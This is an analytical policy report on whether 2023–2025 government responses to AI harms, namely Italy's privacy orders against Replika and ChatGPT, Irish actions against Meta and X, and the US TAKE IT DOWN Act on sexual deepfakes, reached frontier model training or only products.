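# Policy responses to AI harms from 2023 to 2025 and whether they reached frontier training

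## How to tell whether a response reaches deployment or training

Between 2023 and 2025, AI systems were involved in teenage suicides, sexual deepfakes of real people (fabricated images or video), offensive outbursts and privacy breaches. Families sued, and governments responded with orders, lawsuits and statutes. A government can restrict AI products by limiting who may use them, what they may display and how they must treat a user in distress. It can also restrict the training of more capable models, the large computing runs that produce the next generation of products. Restrictions on products can leave training unrestricted, so a company that has to close its chatbot to children may legally start training a much larger model in the same month.

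To forecast the pace of AI, we need to know whether a response reached deployment or training. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, breaks the growth in computing for AI into three factors. Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times more computation per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times more on them, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold. Together, these factors produce roughly elevenfold growth a year, which the report rounds down to ten. An age limit on a chatbot doesn't change the chips or the algorithms, and it could slow spending only if companies lost enough revenue to concern investors. A cap on the size of training runs would affect the growth directly.

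Product rules may still matter a good deal for forecasts of how fast AI spreads. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *My AI Opinions* treats regulation as a very strong reason to expect a long gap between the arrival of highly capable AI and its wide adoption. As for limits on training, European policy experts surveyed in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) thought it rather unlikely that governments would significantly restrict ever larger models for safety reasons. However, Genewein and colleagues argue that large, visible accidents could make further scaling politically or commercially infeasible even where it was still technically possible. The injuries of 2023 to 2025 were not accidents on that scale, but the responses to them give an early indication of whether governments will restrict deployment or training.

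### Who controls each stage

An AI product passes through several stages before it reaches users, and different companies may control them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes most of the sequence. Developers first collect text, images and audio, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and harmful material. In the next stage, pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but is not yet fit for customers. The developer controls both stages, though some developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which then have some control as well.

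Pretraining on this scale is hard to hide because, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out, regulators can track who is scaling up through their use of chips and energy. That explains the appeal of the compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations used in training above which a rule applies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites thresholds of 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10^26 in President Biden's executive order on AI. Laws on frontier models, the most capable of their time, have developed alongside the responses to injuries but separately from them.

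In post-training, the developer shapes how the base model follows instructions, what it refuses, and how it answers someone in despair. Internal testing follows and often overlaps with post-training, because developers alternate between the two until the model meets their specifications. A developer may also use the model inside the company, where outsiders know little about it. All of this is development. Deployment begins when the developer releases the model and chooses who gets access. It can offer its own product, sell other companies access to the model for use in their software, or publish the weights (the numbers that make up the model) for anyone to download. Published weights can't be recalled.

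ChatGPT combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat interface, content filters and web access. A chatbot's operator is the company that makes it available to users. OpenAI is both developer and operator of ChatGPT, while Snap operates My AI, the chatbot inside Snapchat, on a model from OpenAI. The Center for American Progress's *To Implement AI Responsibly, Third-Party Deployments Must Require Safeguards* (2024) found that users' complaints about My AI went only to Snapchat, and that operators were largely free to leave a developer's safety filters off. App stores and social platforms control distribution. Google Play, for instance, required generative AI apps on Android to include a way to report bad output. Finally, users decide how to use the product, within the limits the operator sets.

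Some operators retrain the models they buy, which blurs the boundary between developer and operator. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) weighs placing duties directly on these firms against placing them on the upstream company whose model they modify. The choice affects training. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) warns that enforcement against individual application developers may miss the largest firms, which have the most influence over the direction of the technology.

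### Post-training, the awkward middle case

Suppose a regulator orders a company to stop its chatbot from encouraging self-harm. The company may have to retrain the model, and in that sense the order reaches training. But the retraining only teaches the model to answer certain messages differently, and does not require a smaller model or fewer chips.

Developers use post-training both to change how a model treats users and to make it more capable, which can cause confusion. In reinforcement learning, they reward a model for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones. This can teach a model to respond with care to a suicidal user, but it can also teach mathematics and programming, where the reward comes from answers a computer can check. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes post-training as increasingly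 critical and resource-intensive since late 2024. A forecaster can therefore learn little from news that an order "forced retraining" without knowing which kind of retraining it was. A cap on reinforcement learning for programming would slow capability gains, but teaching a model when to mention a helpline probably would not.

The companies' own work supports that guess. Anthropic says it shapes how its model Claude handles conversations about suicide through reinforcement learning and a system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. It ran its tests without the system prompt, so the scores mostly reflect training. In longer conversations Claude Opus 4.5, which is also the more capable model, responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, against 56% for the older Opus 4.1. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025)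 also reports a gain between two versions of GPT-5. On difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the new version scored 91% for compliance with the company's guidelines under automated grading, against 77% for the earlier one. OpenAI attributes the improvement to post-training and changes in the product.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) also reports a test for side effects of giving ChatGPT short notes about earlier warning signs from the same user. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with the notes and replies without them. The test covered only the notes in ordinary chat, so it does not prove that safety training leaves performance on harder tasks intact. Still, it would be surprising if training about crisis lines made a model worse at mathematics.

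### Five questions

Counting laws would be a quicker way to find out where governments have intervened, and researchers have tried it. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced that MIT researchers had classified more than 1,000 governance documents. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the documents mention risks most often at the deployment stage and the operation and monitoring stage. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) finds that obligations in security rules also concentrate near deployment, although problems such as poisoned training data enter the model earlier.

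These counts are suggestive but weak evidence here. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 684 federal documents from the MIT project, notes that the collection mixes proposed texts with enacted ones, that a language model classified the documents, and that the collection mostly excludes general laws that happen to apply to AI. The last limit is serious because a family that sues over a death, or a privacy regulator that blocks a chatbot, usually relies on such a law. Responses therefore need to be read one at a time, with the same questions asked of each.

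1. What event triggered it? The answer may be a particular death, a wave of fake images, or nothing that has happened yet.
2. Whom does it bind? It may be the developer, the operator, a platform, an app store or the user. Where one company is both developer and operator, the question is in which role the rule binds it.
3. What act does it regulate? Publishing an image, admitting a child to a service and starting a training run are different acts, even when the same company performs all of them.
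4. Does the duty begin before or after release?
5. Does it change the data, the compute or the permission for training?

Only the fifth decides how far a response reaches into training. The others help to explain why it reached that far and no further.

The first question is whether a measure is a harm-driven response or a precautionary law. A harm-driven response is one its authors justify by an injury that has already happened, whereas a precautionary law is justified mainly by a feared harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which early action may prove ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) gives the standard argument for acting in advance, that harms from AI can go unnoticed or be hard to measure, so that lawsuits come too late or never.

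Harm-driven responses often govern products after release, and precautionary laws often govern training before it, but the definitions don't require this. A legislature could respond to a death by requiring tests before the next launch. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that many rules about the uses of AI are preemptive, imposing duties before any misuse occurs. Motive, timing and target can vary independently, so each needs its own question. When a law has mixed motives, the best guides are what its sponsors cited when they introduced the text and whether a draft existed before the injury.

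### Four grades of effect on training

| Grade | What the response does | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| None | Companies can comply without altering a model | A platform must take down a reported image |
| Indirect | It raises costs or prompts new post-training, but sets no terms for training runs | A court awards damages over a chatbot's replies |
| Conditions on training | The developer must do something in order to train a model, or to release or use the result | A developer must exclude certain personal data, or test any model above a compute threshold |
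| Limits on training | It caps or forbids training by size, capability or pace | A government halts new frontier runs |

The grades do not measure severity. A total ban on a companion app for minors could bankrupt its operator without affecting frontier training, while a halt to training could leave every existing product on sale. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes requiring companies to spend all of their compute on inference (running existing models) for outside customers. This would stop frontier training but keep ChatGPT and its rivals running. A milder version would reserve 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research. Another would let companies use only models at least nine months old to automate their own AI research. *The Closing Window* (2026) likewise recommends that any restraint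 on advanced AI leave existing systems running, because this makes restraint less damaging economically and easier politically.

The grades also don't capture everything that affects capability. Goemans and colleagues stress that systems also improve outside ordinary training, through more computation when they are used and through added software and tools. With one such technique, a small model, Qwen3-4B, performed about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. A strict product rule could therefore reduce what AI does in the world without affecting any training run, and capability would still grow somewhat under a limit on training.

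### An invented rule: referral to a crisis line

After a teenager who confided in a chatbot dies, a legislature might pass a statute requiring any company that offers a chatbot to the public to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. The statute is harm-driven because a death prompted it. It binds the operator and regulates a moment in a conversation. The duty applies once the product has users, although a sensible company would prepare before launch. The statute doesn't regulate training data or compute, or require permission to train.

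The grade depends on how companies comply. Anthropic's published protocol on suicide and self-harm combines model training, automated detection of worrying messages, and a banner on Claude's website that directs users to crisis services. An operator could satisfy the invented statute with only detection and a banner, and the grade would then be none. A small firm without access to the model's weights could comply only in this way. If a developer chose to retrain its model, the grade would be indirect. When the text of a rule and the conduct of companies suggest different grades, the higher one should count, because that makes it harder to conclude that the rule did not affect training.

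Small changes in drafting would move the statute up the scale. If it required developers to pass a referral test before releasing any new model, it would set a condition on training. The pass mark would then matter a great deal. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, so a standard that allowed no failures would have kept even that model off the market. The developer could still have trained its successor for internal use, but without customer revenue to fund it.

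### What would count against the claim

This report tests the claim that government responses to AI harms have not reached frontier training. The clearest counterexample would be a statute, order or judgment that responds to a harm by capping training compute, banning a training run or requiring a licence for one. An order to delete a frontier model, or to remove data that its developer could not replace, would also count. So would good evidence, from internal documents or testimony, that a developer delayed or shrank a frontier training run because of a lawsuit or a product rule. This last kind of counterexample would be the easiest to miss because companies rarely publish their training plans.

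Neither safety retraining nor the withdrawal of a product would refute the claim. A precautionary law that limited training would matter greatly to a forecaster, but it would not show that injuries had led to the limit. Continued growth in training is only weak support for the claim, because investment and competition could increase training even while liability slowed it slightly, and that slowing would not be detectable from the totals.

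## Italy's orders against Replika and ChatGPT, 2023 to 2026

The earliest case that might refute the claim comes from Italy. On 30 March 2023 the country's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an order objecting to how OpenAI had trained the models behind ChatGPT, and Italians lost access to it for about four weeks. The Garante had issued a similar order against Replika, a companion chatbot, eight weeks earlier. It relied on privacy law in both cases because no AI law yet applied.

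### How a privacy regulator could act within days

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the "processing" of personal data, which includes collecting web pages for training, storing a user's chats and generating a sentence about a real person. A company needs one of six legal bases to process personal data, and three matter most for chatbots. The company can get the person's consent, show that it needs the data to perform a contract with that person, or claim a "legitimate interest" in using the data. If it relies on legitimate interest, people have a right to object. The regulation also applies to companies based outside Europe if they offer services to people in Europe.

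If a company breaks these rules, a national authority can limit or forbid the processing without proving an injury or waiting for a new statute. In urgent cases the Garante's president can sign an order alone, but it lapses unless the four-member board ratifies it at a meeting within thirty days. A company that ignores the order risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and Italian law adds criminal penalties.

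The EU's AI Act was still a draft in early 2023, but an article in Il Foglio (2023) pointed out that Europe already regulated AI through its data protection law, the GDPR. Chatbots collect personal data when users confide in them, and their training data includes many names and biographies. The GDPR therefore applied to development as well as deployment, which makes it a better test of whether policy responses reached frontier training than a law that covers only products.

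### Replika

Journalists had tested Replika and reported that it gave children unsuitable replies. The resulting order, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), describes an app with almost no barrier to minors. The app stores rated it for people over 17, while its own terms banned children under 13 and required a parent's permission up to 18. But users registered with only a name, an email address and a gender, and nothing happened when they admitted to being underage. Some app store reviewers complained of sexual content. Luka, the American company behind Replika, also advertised it as a way to improve mood and calm anxiety, which the Garante thought increased the risk to emotionally fragile people.

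In a few lines of legal argument, the Garante said it could not tell which legal basis Luka relied on, because Replika's privacy policy did not explain how the company used children's data. It ruled out a contract as the basis because minors in Italy can't legally enter into one for this kind of service. The Garante ordered Luka to stop processing the data of everyone in Italy, including adults, as soon as the company received the order. It is debatable whether this was a response to harm, since the Garante cited bad replies that people had already received but named no injured child and argued mainly from risk.

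Luka blocked the Replika app and website in Italy, then spent months trying to get the order lifted. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) lists what the company said it had changed. New users had to give a date of birth that made them at least 18, and anyone who gave a later date had to wait 24 hours before trying again. Software checked conversations for signs that a user was a minor. Luka also stopped offering sexual conversations to new users everywhere, and promised that Italians would get only a free version and a paid one with "romantic" but not sexual content.

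On 22 June 2023 the Garante suspended its order on six conditions. It asked for a clearer privacy notice, an age gate, the waiting period, simple ways for users to exercise their data rights, and plans for keeping minors out and for letting users flag inappropriate replies. These conditions covered the product, though the data rights included a right to object to processing, which might in theory have affected training. The Garante did not ask Luka to change its model.

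Almost two years later, Garante Privacy's *AI* (2025), a press statement of 19 May 2025, announced that the Garante had fined Luka €5 million because the company had identified no legal basis for processing personal data by February 2023, had published an inadequate privacy policy and had not checked users' ages. Luka's new age check was still deficient, so the Garante ordered further corrections. Luka appealed.

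Luka told the Garante in 2023 that it refined its language model with fragments of users' conversations, after removing names and other identifiers. The Garante left the legality of that practice to a separate inquiry. It opened that inquiry in May 2025, more than two years after the emergency order, by asking Luka what data it used and how it protected them. Even a severe outcome would provide little evidence about frontier training, since Luka runs a companion app and does not compete to build the most capable models.

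### ChatGPT leaves Italy and returns

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats. It also exposed payment-related information for 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour window, according to Clifford Chance's *The Italian Data Protection Authority halts ChatGPT's data processing* (2023). The leak may have affected 440 people in Italy. OpenAI fixed the bug the same day.

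The Garante opened an inquiry after reading about the bug in the press, but its order of 30 March went far beyond the bug. It objected that OpenAI didn't properly inform the people whose data it collected, that ChatGPT made false statements about real people, and that nothing stopped children under 13 from using it. It also found no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train the models. The Garante introduced this last objection with "more importantly" in its public statement, which Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023) reproduces. A small leak thus led a regulator to examine training, which was unrelated to the leak. Other incidents could have the same effect, so a forecaster shouldn't assume that a response will address only the harm that prompted it.

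The order limited all processing of the data of people in Italy, which, read literally, included training. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that OpenAI responded by blocking users in Italy. A company can quickly block a website in one country, but it has no comparably quick way to remove the data of people there from a model it has already trained. After a video call on 5 April and two letters from OpenAI, the Garante offered to suspend the order. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, the first seven of which OpenAI had to meet before the service could return.

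| Condition | Deadline in 2023 | What it governed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Publish a notice telling users and non-users how training uses their data | 30 April | Information about training |
| 2. Let anyone, user or not, object to training on data obtained from third parties | 30 April | Training data |
| 3. Let people have false statements about them corrected or, if that is impossible, their data erased | 30 April | Product, mainly |
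| 4. Show users the notice before they register | 30 April | Product |
| 5. Stop citing the contract with users as the basis for training on their data, and rely on consent or legitimate interest | 30 April | Training data |
| 6. Let users object to training on their own chats, if the basis is legitimate interest | 30 April | Training data |
| 7. Add an age gate based on the age users declare | 30 April | Product |
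| 8. Submit a plan for real age verification, to start by 30 September | 31 May | Product |
| 9. Run an information campaign in the Italian media about training and the right to erasure | 15 May | Information about training |

Five of the nine conditions mention training, but only three affect which data OpenAI could use. None concerns computing power, the size of a model or the models that OpenAI had already trained. Condition 5 covered only users' data and let OpenAI choose between consent and legitimate interest. OpenAI chose legitimate interest, under which training can continue unless someone objects. If the Garante had insisted on consent and extended the condition to data from the web, OpenAI would have had to ask everyone who appears on the pages it collects, which is hardly possible.

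ChatGPT was back in Italy on 28 April, 29 days after the order (ANSA, *ChatGPT available in Italy again*, 2023). OpenAI now asked new users for a date of birth, refused those under 13 and required teenagers to confirm that a parent had agreed. In September it hired the firm Yoti to verify ages in Italy, for example by estimating them from a selfie. Legislators elsewhere later proposed stricter checks for chatbots.

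For the media campaign, OpenAI arranged an interview with its chief technology officer and bought space in two newspapers without first agreeing the content with the Garante, which protested strongly. More than a third of the later fine stemmed from this disagreement.

### A fine that did not last

Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), or decision 755, fined OpenAI €15 million. The Garante announced the fine, about 1.6% of OpenAI's 2023 revenue, on 20 December. The decision contains the most detailed account of what the Garante thought was wrong with the training, and its finding is narrower than one might expect from the March 2023 order.

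OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By its own account, it began to document a legal basis for training on 11 January 2023 and finished a first draft on 24 February. The Garante therefore concluded that OpenAI could not show it had chosen a legal basis before it began training. The finding concerns missing documentation, which is serious in privacy law because people cannot contest a use of their data if the company has never stated its grounds. The Garante left it to the Irish authority to decide whether legitimate interest can justify training a model on the personal data of people who never used it, and to handle the complaint about false statements.

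OpenAI argued that it had done the early training in the United States, before it offered anything to Europeans, and that it had launched ChatGPT as a research preview without expecting a mass audience. The Garante answered that European law had applied since the release because the company had chosen to offer a free service online worldwide. On that reasoning, the authority's power over training began with deployment, and it probably could not have acted against a foreign developer that kept a model for internal use.

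OpenAI's fine consisted of €9 million for the missing legal basis, poor privacy notices and lack of age checks; €5.68 million for the failed media campaign; and €320,000 for reporting the March leak to the Irish authority instead of the Garante. The decision also ordered a new six-month campaign. It did not require OpenAI to delete or retrain a model, or to discard data it had already used.

The Irish authority kept appearing in the Italian case because of the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule. Under that rule, a company with a main or only establishment in the EU deals with one lead authority on cross-border matters, that of the country where the establishment is. A company without one deals with each national authority separately. OpenAI had no EU establishment when ChatGPT was launched, so the Garante could act. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and Ireland's Data Protection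 Commission recognised the subsidiary as an EU establishment on 15 February 2024, nearly nine months before the Garante's decision.

The Court of Rome suspended the decision on 21 March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) sets out the court's reasons, which were published later that spring. The court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, that the Garante no longer had the power to decide. The Garante argued that it kept jurisdiction over infringements that had ended before February 2024. But the court relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, the body that coordinates the national authorities, under which pending cases move to the lead authority once a company has a main establishment in the EU. The court reasoned that if jurisdiction depended on whether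 an infringement had ended, an authority would have to examine the substance of a case before it knew whether it had jurisdiction.

The judgment therefore does not settle whether the training was lawful. ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the original allegations. Under the court's reasoning, Italy also keeps its urgent powers, because the GDPR lets a national authority take provisional measures in exceptional cases, even against a company whose lead authority is in another country. Italy could probably block a chatbot again, but fining the company afterward would be harder.

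### What the objection to training achieved

The ChatGPT case is the best counterexample so far to the claim that responses to AI harms do not reach training. The Garante explicitly objected to training, interrupted a service that ran on GPT-3.5 and, for paying users, GPT-4, and got a leading developer to accept rules about training data. On the four-grade scale, the April 2023 order belongs under conditions on training rather than purely product rules.

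The conditions were light, however. OpenAI told the Garante that more than 99% of its pretraining data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. It also said that it could not remove all personal information in advance, because models need it to learn how language works, and the Garante did not require it to try. OpenAI said that when someone asks for erasure, it stops ChatGPT from showing the data and filters them out of the training of future models. Each request removes so little from a dataset of that size that it would take an enormous number of them to affect what a model can do.

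Users' own chats could matter more, since OpenAI uses them in post-training. But OpenAI says users could already opt out of this, by writing to customer support since the launch and through an online form since February 2023, so Condition 6 mostly made an existing choice easier to find. The larger change was for people who did not use ChatGPT, who had no way to opt out until the Garante intervened. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) is sceptical of the fines but credits the 2023 order with quick, concrete changes to a product with hundreds of millions of users. That seems right, though most of those changes were to the product rather than to how the models were trained.

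The best support for the counterexample is that the Garante did not decide whether legitimate interest covers training on scraped web pages. If a European authority or court ruled that it does not, developers would lose their main legal ground for using Europeans' personal data. That could amount to an order to remove data they cannot replace, which would refute the claim. As of March 2026, none had done so. Spanish, Polish, French and German authorities had all opened investigations into ChatGPT in 2023, but none had published a final decision on its launch. The Garante blocked DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, accusing the company of failing to engage with the GDPR, but that ban only keeps the service out of the Italian market and does not stop the company from training models.

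### Ireland, Meta and X

The Irish authority's dealings with Meta and X in 2024 concerned training more directly than anything the Garante did. Meta planned to train language models on the public Facebook and Instagram posts of adults across the EU and its closest neighbours. In June 2024, after what Cross-Border Data Forum calls intensive engagement, Meta agreed to pause. The Irish authority then asked the European Data Protection Board for a formal opinion on AI models, which the board adopted that December. Meanwhile, Meta rewrote its notices, made it easier to object, and added steps to remove identifying details from the data and filter the model's output. It started training on the posts in May 2025, after a pause of about eleven months.

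In August 2024 the authority made an urgent application to the Irish High Court to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. No lead authority had used such powers against an AI company before. X agreed to suspend the disputed processing permanently, whereas Meta's suspension was temporary. The case ended in September, after about a month.

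In both cases a regulator kept a specific body of data out of training, at least for a time, without imposing a fine. The Garante had little influence on training by comparison, and it spent years on a penalty that a court then annulled. The Irish actions also count as conditions on training on the scale, and the agreement with X was the strictest of them.

The Irish cases are weaker evidence on whether injuries lead to limits. The Irish authority objected to the use of people's posts without adequate safeguards, and was not responding to a death, fake image or leak. It stepped in before Meta's planned training had begun, so that pause is better described as precautionary. Neither agreement restricted how large a model the companies could train, and they could still use posts from other parts of the world and the rest of the web. Cross-Border Data Forum's account mentions no frontier training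 run that Meta or xAI delayed or shrank for lack of European posts.

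## Sexual deepfakes and the TAKE IT DOWN Act, 2024 to 2026

The US Congress wrote a new law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, to address fake sexual images of real people. The pressure for it began in schools. Miers (2025) recounts in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* that in October 2023, classmates of two high school students took public photos from the students' social media profiles and turned them into explicit fakes with "nudify" tools, which use AI to undress the person in a picture. In January 2024, fake sexual images of Taylor Swift spread so widely on X that the platform temporarily blocked searches for her name. Swift's case was far better known, but it was the students' families who asked for a federal law, at a hearing that June. *Fake Images and Real Victims*, Beck's article for the news site Court Watch, says that testimony from young victims added to the pressure on Congress. One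 of them was Elliston Berry, who was 14 when a classmate made the images.

Some of this conduct was already a crime in some states. Almost every state had at least one law on deepfakes before Congress acted, according to Beck, and California's governor signed several more in 2024. That count probably overstates the protection, since some states' first deepfake laws dealt with election videos. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, describe the state criminal rules as a patchwork. State laws were also hard to enforce against websites, because Section 230, a 1996 federal law, shields sites from most liability for what their users post. Since 2022 federal law had let people sue whoever shared a real intimate image of them, but a lawsuit can take years, and the image may stay online meanwhile.

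In June 2024, Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the bill that became the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). María Elvira Salazar sponsored it in the House. Senator Cory Booker delayed the bill, objecting to vague wording and to criminal penalties that might reach too far, but he relented under public pressure. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 13 February 2025, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2 on 28 April. President Trump signed it on 19 May, nineteen months after the school cases.

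That is quick for a federal law on online speech, but deepfake pornography had already troubled platforms for nearly a decade, as the law firm Willkie notes in *Congress Passes Take It Down Act* (2025). Generative AI made it much more common. Legislators acted once children and their parents could describe the harm to them. The act is therefore a clearer example of a harm-driven response than the Italian orders, which did not identify any injured child.

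### What the act makes a crime

The act makes it a crime to publish certain intimate images and requires platforms to remove them. The criminal part covers both real images and fakes. It defines a fake, or "digital forgery", as an intimate image of an identifiable person, made with AI or any other technical means, that a reasonable person could not distinguish from a real one. A person can be identifiable by their face or by another feature, such as a birthmark. The definition covers altered photographs as well as fully generated images. It excludes obvious cartoons and perhaps also clumsy fakes that still humiliate the person in them.

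The Act makes it a crime to "knowingly publish" a forgery through an online service. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must prove that the person did not consent to publication and had not voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting what the image depicts. They must also prove that the image is not a matter of public concern and that the publisher intended or caused harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational. If the victim is a minor, prosecutors must instead prove that the publisher intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify someone's sexual desire. Older laws continue to govern child sexual abuse material.

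| Act | Longest prison term, adult victim | Longest prison term, minor victim |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a real intimate image or a forgery | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a real image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a forgery | 18 months | 30 months |

Courts must also order restitution and make the offender forfeit any proceeds. A person who lets someone make an image has not, by doing so, agreed to its publication, which matters for couples who photograph each other.

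The act does not punish making a forgery. A student who generates a fake nude of an adult and keeps it on a phone has not broken this law, although threatening to post it would be a crime. Congress did not define "publish", so it is unclear whether sending the picture to one friend counts as publishing.

### A removal request, from filing to penalty

Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a photo-sharing site where someone posts a fake nude of a student is a "covered platform" because it serves the public and mainly carries material from its users. According to official guidance summarised by Inside Privacy (2026), the term also includes social media, messaging and gaming platforms. Congress excluded email, broadband providers and sites that mostly carry content they choose themselves, such as a newspaper with a comments section. But a site that regularly publishes non-consensual intimate images is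 covered even if it selects every picture.

The student doesn't need an account on the site. The request must be in writing and contain four things:

1. a signature, which can be electronic, from the student or an authorised person;
2. enough information for the site to find the picture;
3. a brief statement of a good-faith belief that the student did not consent to its publication;
4. contact details.

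The site then has until nine on Wednesday to take the picture down. Within the same 48 hours it must make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove known identical copies. Platforms can do this by hashing, which turns each file into a short fingerprint that software can compare with others. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone crops or compresses the picture, but a perceptual hash is based on how the picture looks and can still find a match. The law firm Orrick recommends considering perceptual hashing in *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), but adds that nobody yet knows what "reasonable efforts" means. Under the official guidance, which is firmer than the statute, platforms must find duplicates. The guidance also encourages them to share hashes with StopNCII.org, which helps other platforms block the same image.

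If the picture is still up on Wednesday afternoon, the student can report the site to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) directs people to TakeItDown.ftc.gov. The act gives the student no right to sue the site, so enforcement depends on the agency. It can investigate, seek a court order and ask for a civil penalty of up to $53,088 per violation. To obtain the penalty, it must show that the company knew or should have known it was breaking the rule. The money would go to the government, not the student.

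A hundred ignored requests could therefore cost a site about $5.3 million, which might put a small company out of business. A thousand would cost $53 million, less than Meta's daily revenue. For the largest platforms, the prospect of a public case over pictures of children is probably a stronger reason to comply than the penalty.

### Prosecutions and warning letters

The act's criminal provisions took effect when Trump signed it, and prosecutors won the first conviction under them on 7 April 2026. James Strahler, a 37-year-old from Columbus, Ohio, harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated images between December 2024 and June 2025, according to *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio. He sent one victim's co-workers a fake video of her having sex with her father, and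 threatened to circulate images of other women unless their mothers sent nude photos. The act was in force for only the last few weeks of the harassment.

Strahler received fifteen years in prison, according to 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. The sentence is a poor measure of the new law's severity because he also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. The act allows at most two years for publishing a forgery of an adult. Because Strahler pleaded guilty, the court did not test the definition of a forgery. Beck reports that one victim thought the AI images looked glossy and mismatched, so a defence lawyer might have argued that a reasonable person could tell them from real ones.

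In May 2026 prosecutors in Brooklyn charged two more men, who had allegedly posted thousands of images and videos of celebrities, politicians and acquaintances, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York (*Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography*). One man's page on an adult site had drawn at least 2.1 million visits. The next month federal agents seized two domains, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, after a tip from Italian police. The sites had published hundreds of thousands of fakes of famous women, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey (*United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*). A judge approved the seizure after finding probable cause that the domains were being used to violate the act. French police arrested a man in Nice who had allegedly helped run the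 sites.

All of these cases involve prolific offenders or very large collections. Beck doubts that the act will do as much against isolated incidents like the ones that led to it, such as a student making a few pictures of a classmate. Federal prosecutors rarely charge juveniles, so in a school case the removal duty will usually help more than the threat of prison. The duty does not help with pictures sent directly from phone to phone.

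Platforms had a year to prepare for the removal duty, which took effect on 19 May 2026. The week before, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to fifteen companies, including Apple, Discord, Reddit, Snapchat and TikTok, to remind them of the deadline. The FTC opened its complaint site on 19 May (FTC, 2026), and the next day it sent warning letters to twelve companies that offer nudify tools.

The agency does not seem to have sued or fined any platform under the act since then, though it may have unannounced investigations. Its consumer alert of 23 September still explained how to complain and asked people to help hold platforms accountable. Four months is a short time for a federal agency to build a case, so the lack of one is weak evidence of whether platforms are complying.

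### The companies behind the picture

Strahler had installed more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models on one phone. Prosecutors announced no charges against the companies that supplied these tools, and the act would have provided little basis for charging them. A company that trains an image model does not "knowingly publish" a forgery of a particular person when a customer makes one. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *President Trump Signs “Take It Down Act” Into Law* (2025), reads the criminal part as aimed at users who post images, not at the platforms that host them. The act mentions machine learning and AI only in its list of ways to make a forgery.

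The act does not require developers to keep nude images out of the training data for image models, or to test before release whether a model will undress a person in a photograph. Either rule would have set a condition on training. A platform can meet every duty in the act without altering a model, so the act's effect on training is "none" on the four-grade scale.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which all train large AI models, each received one of the fifteen reminder letters, but the letters concerned their role as hosts of other people's pictures.

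Sellers of undressing apps are a more complicated case, because the FTC does try to apply the act to them. When it announced its letters of 20 May, the FTC (2026) objected that the twelve companies gave people no way to request the removal of images on their platforms. It did not claim that the act forbids selling the tool. On this theory, a company could keep selling it if the company added a request form and removed reported pictures within 48 hours. An app that sends the picture to the customer and keeps no copy might have nothing to remove.

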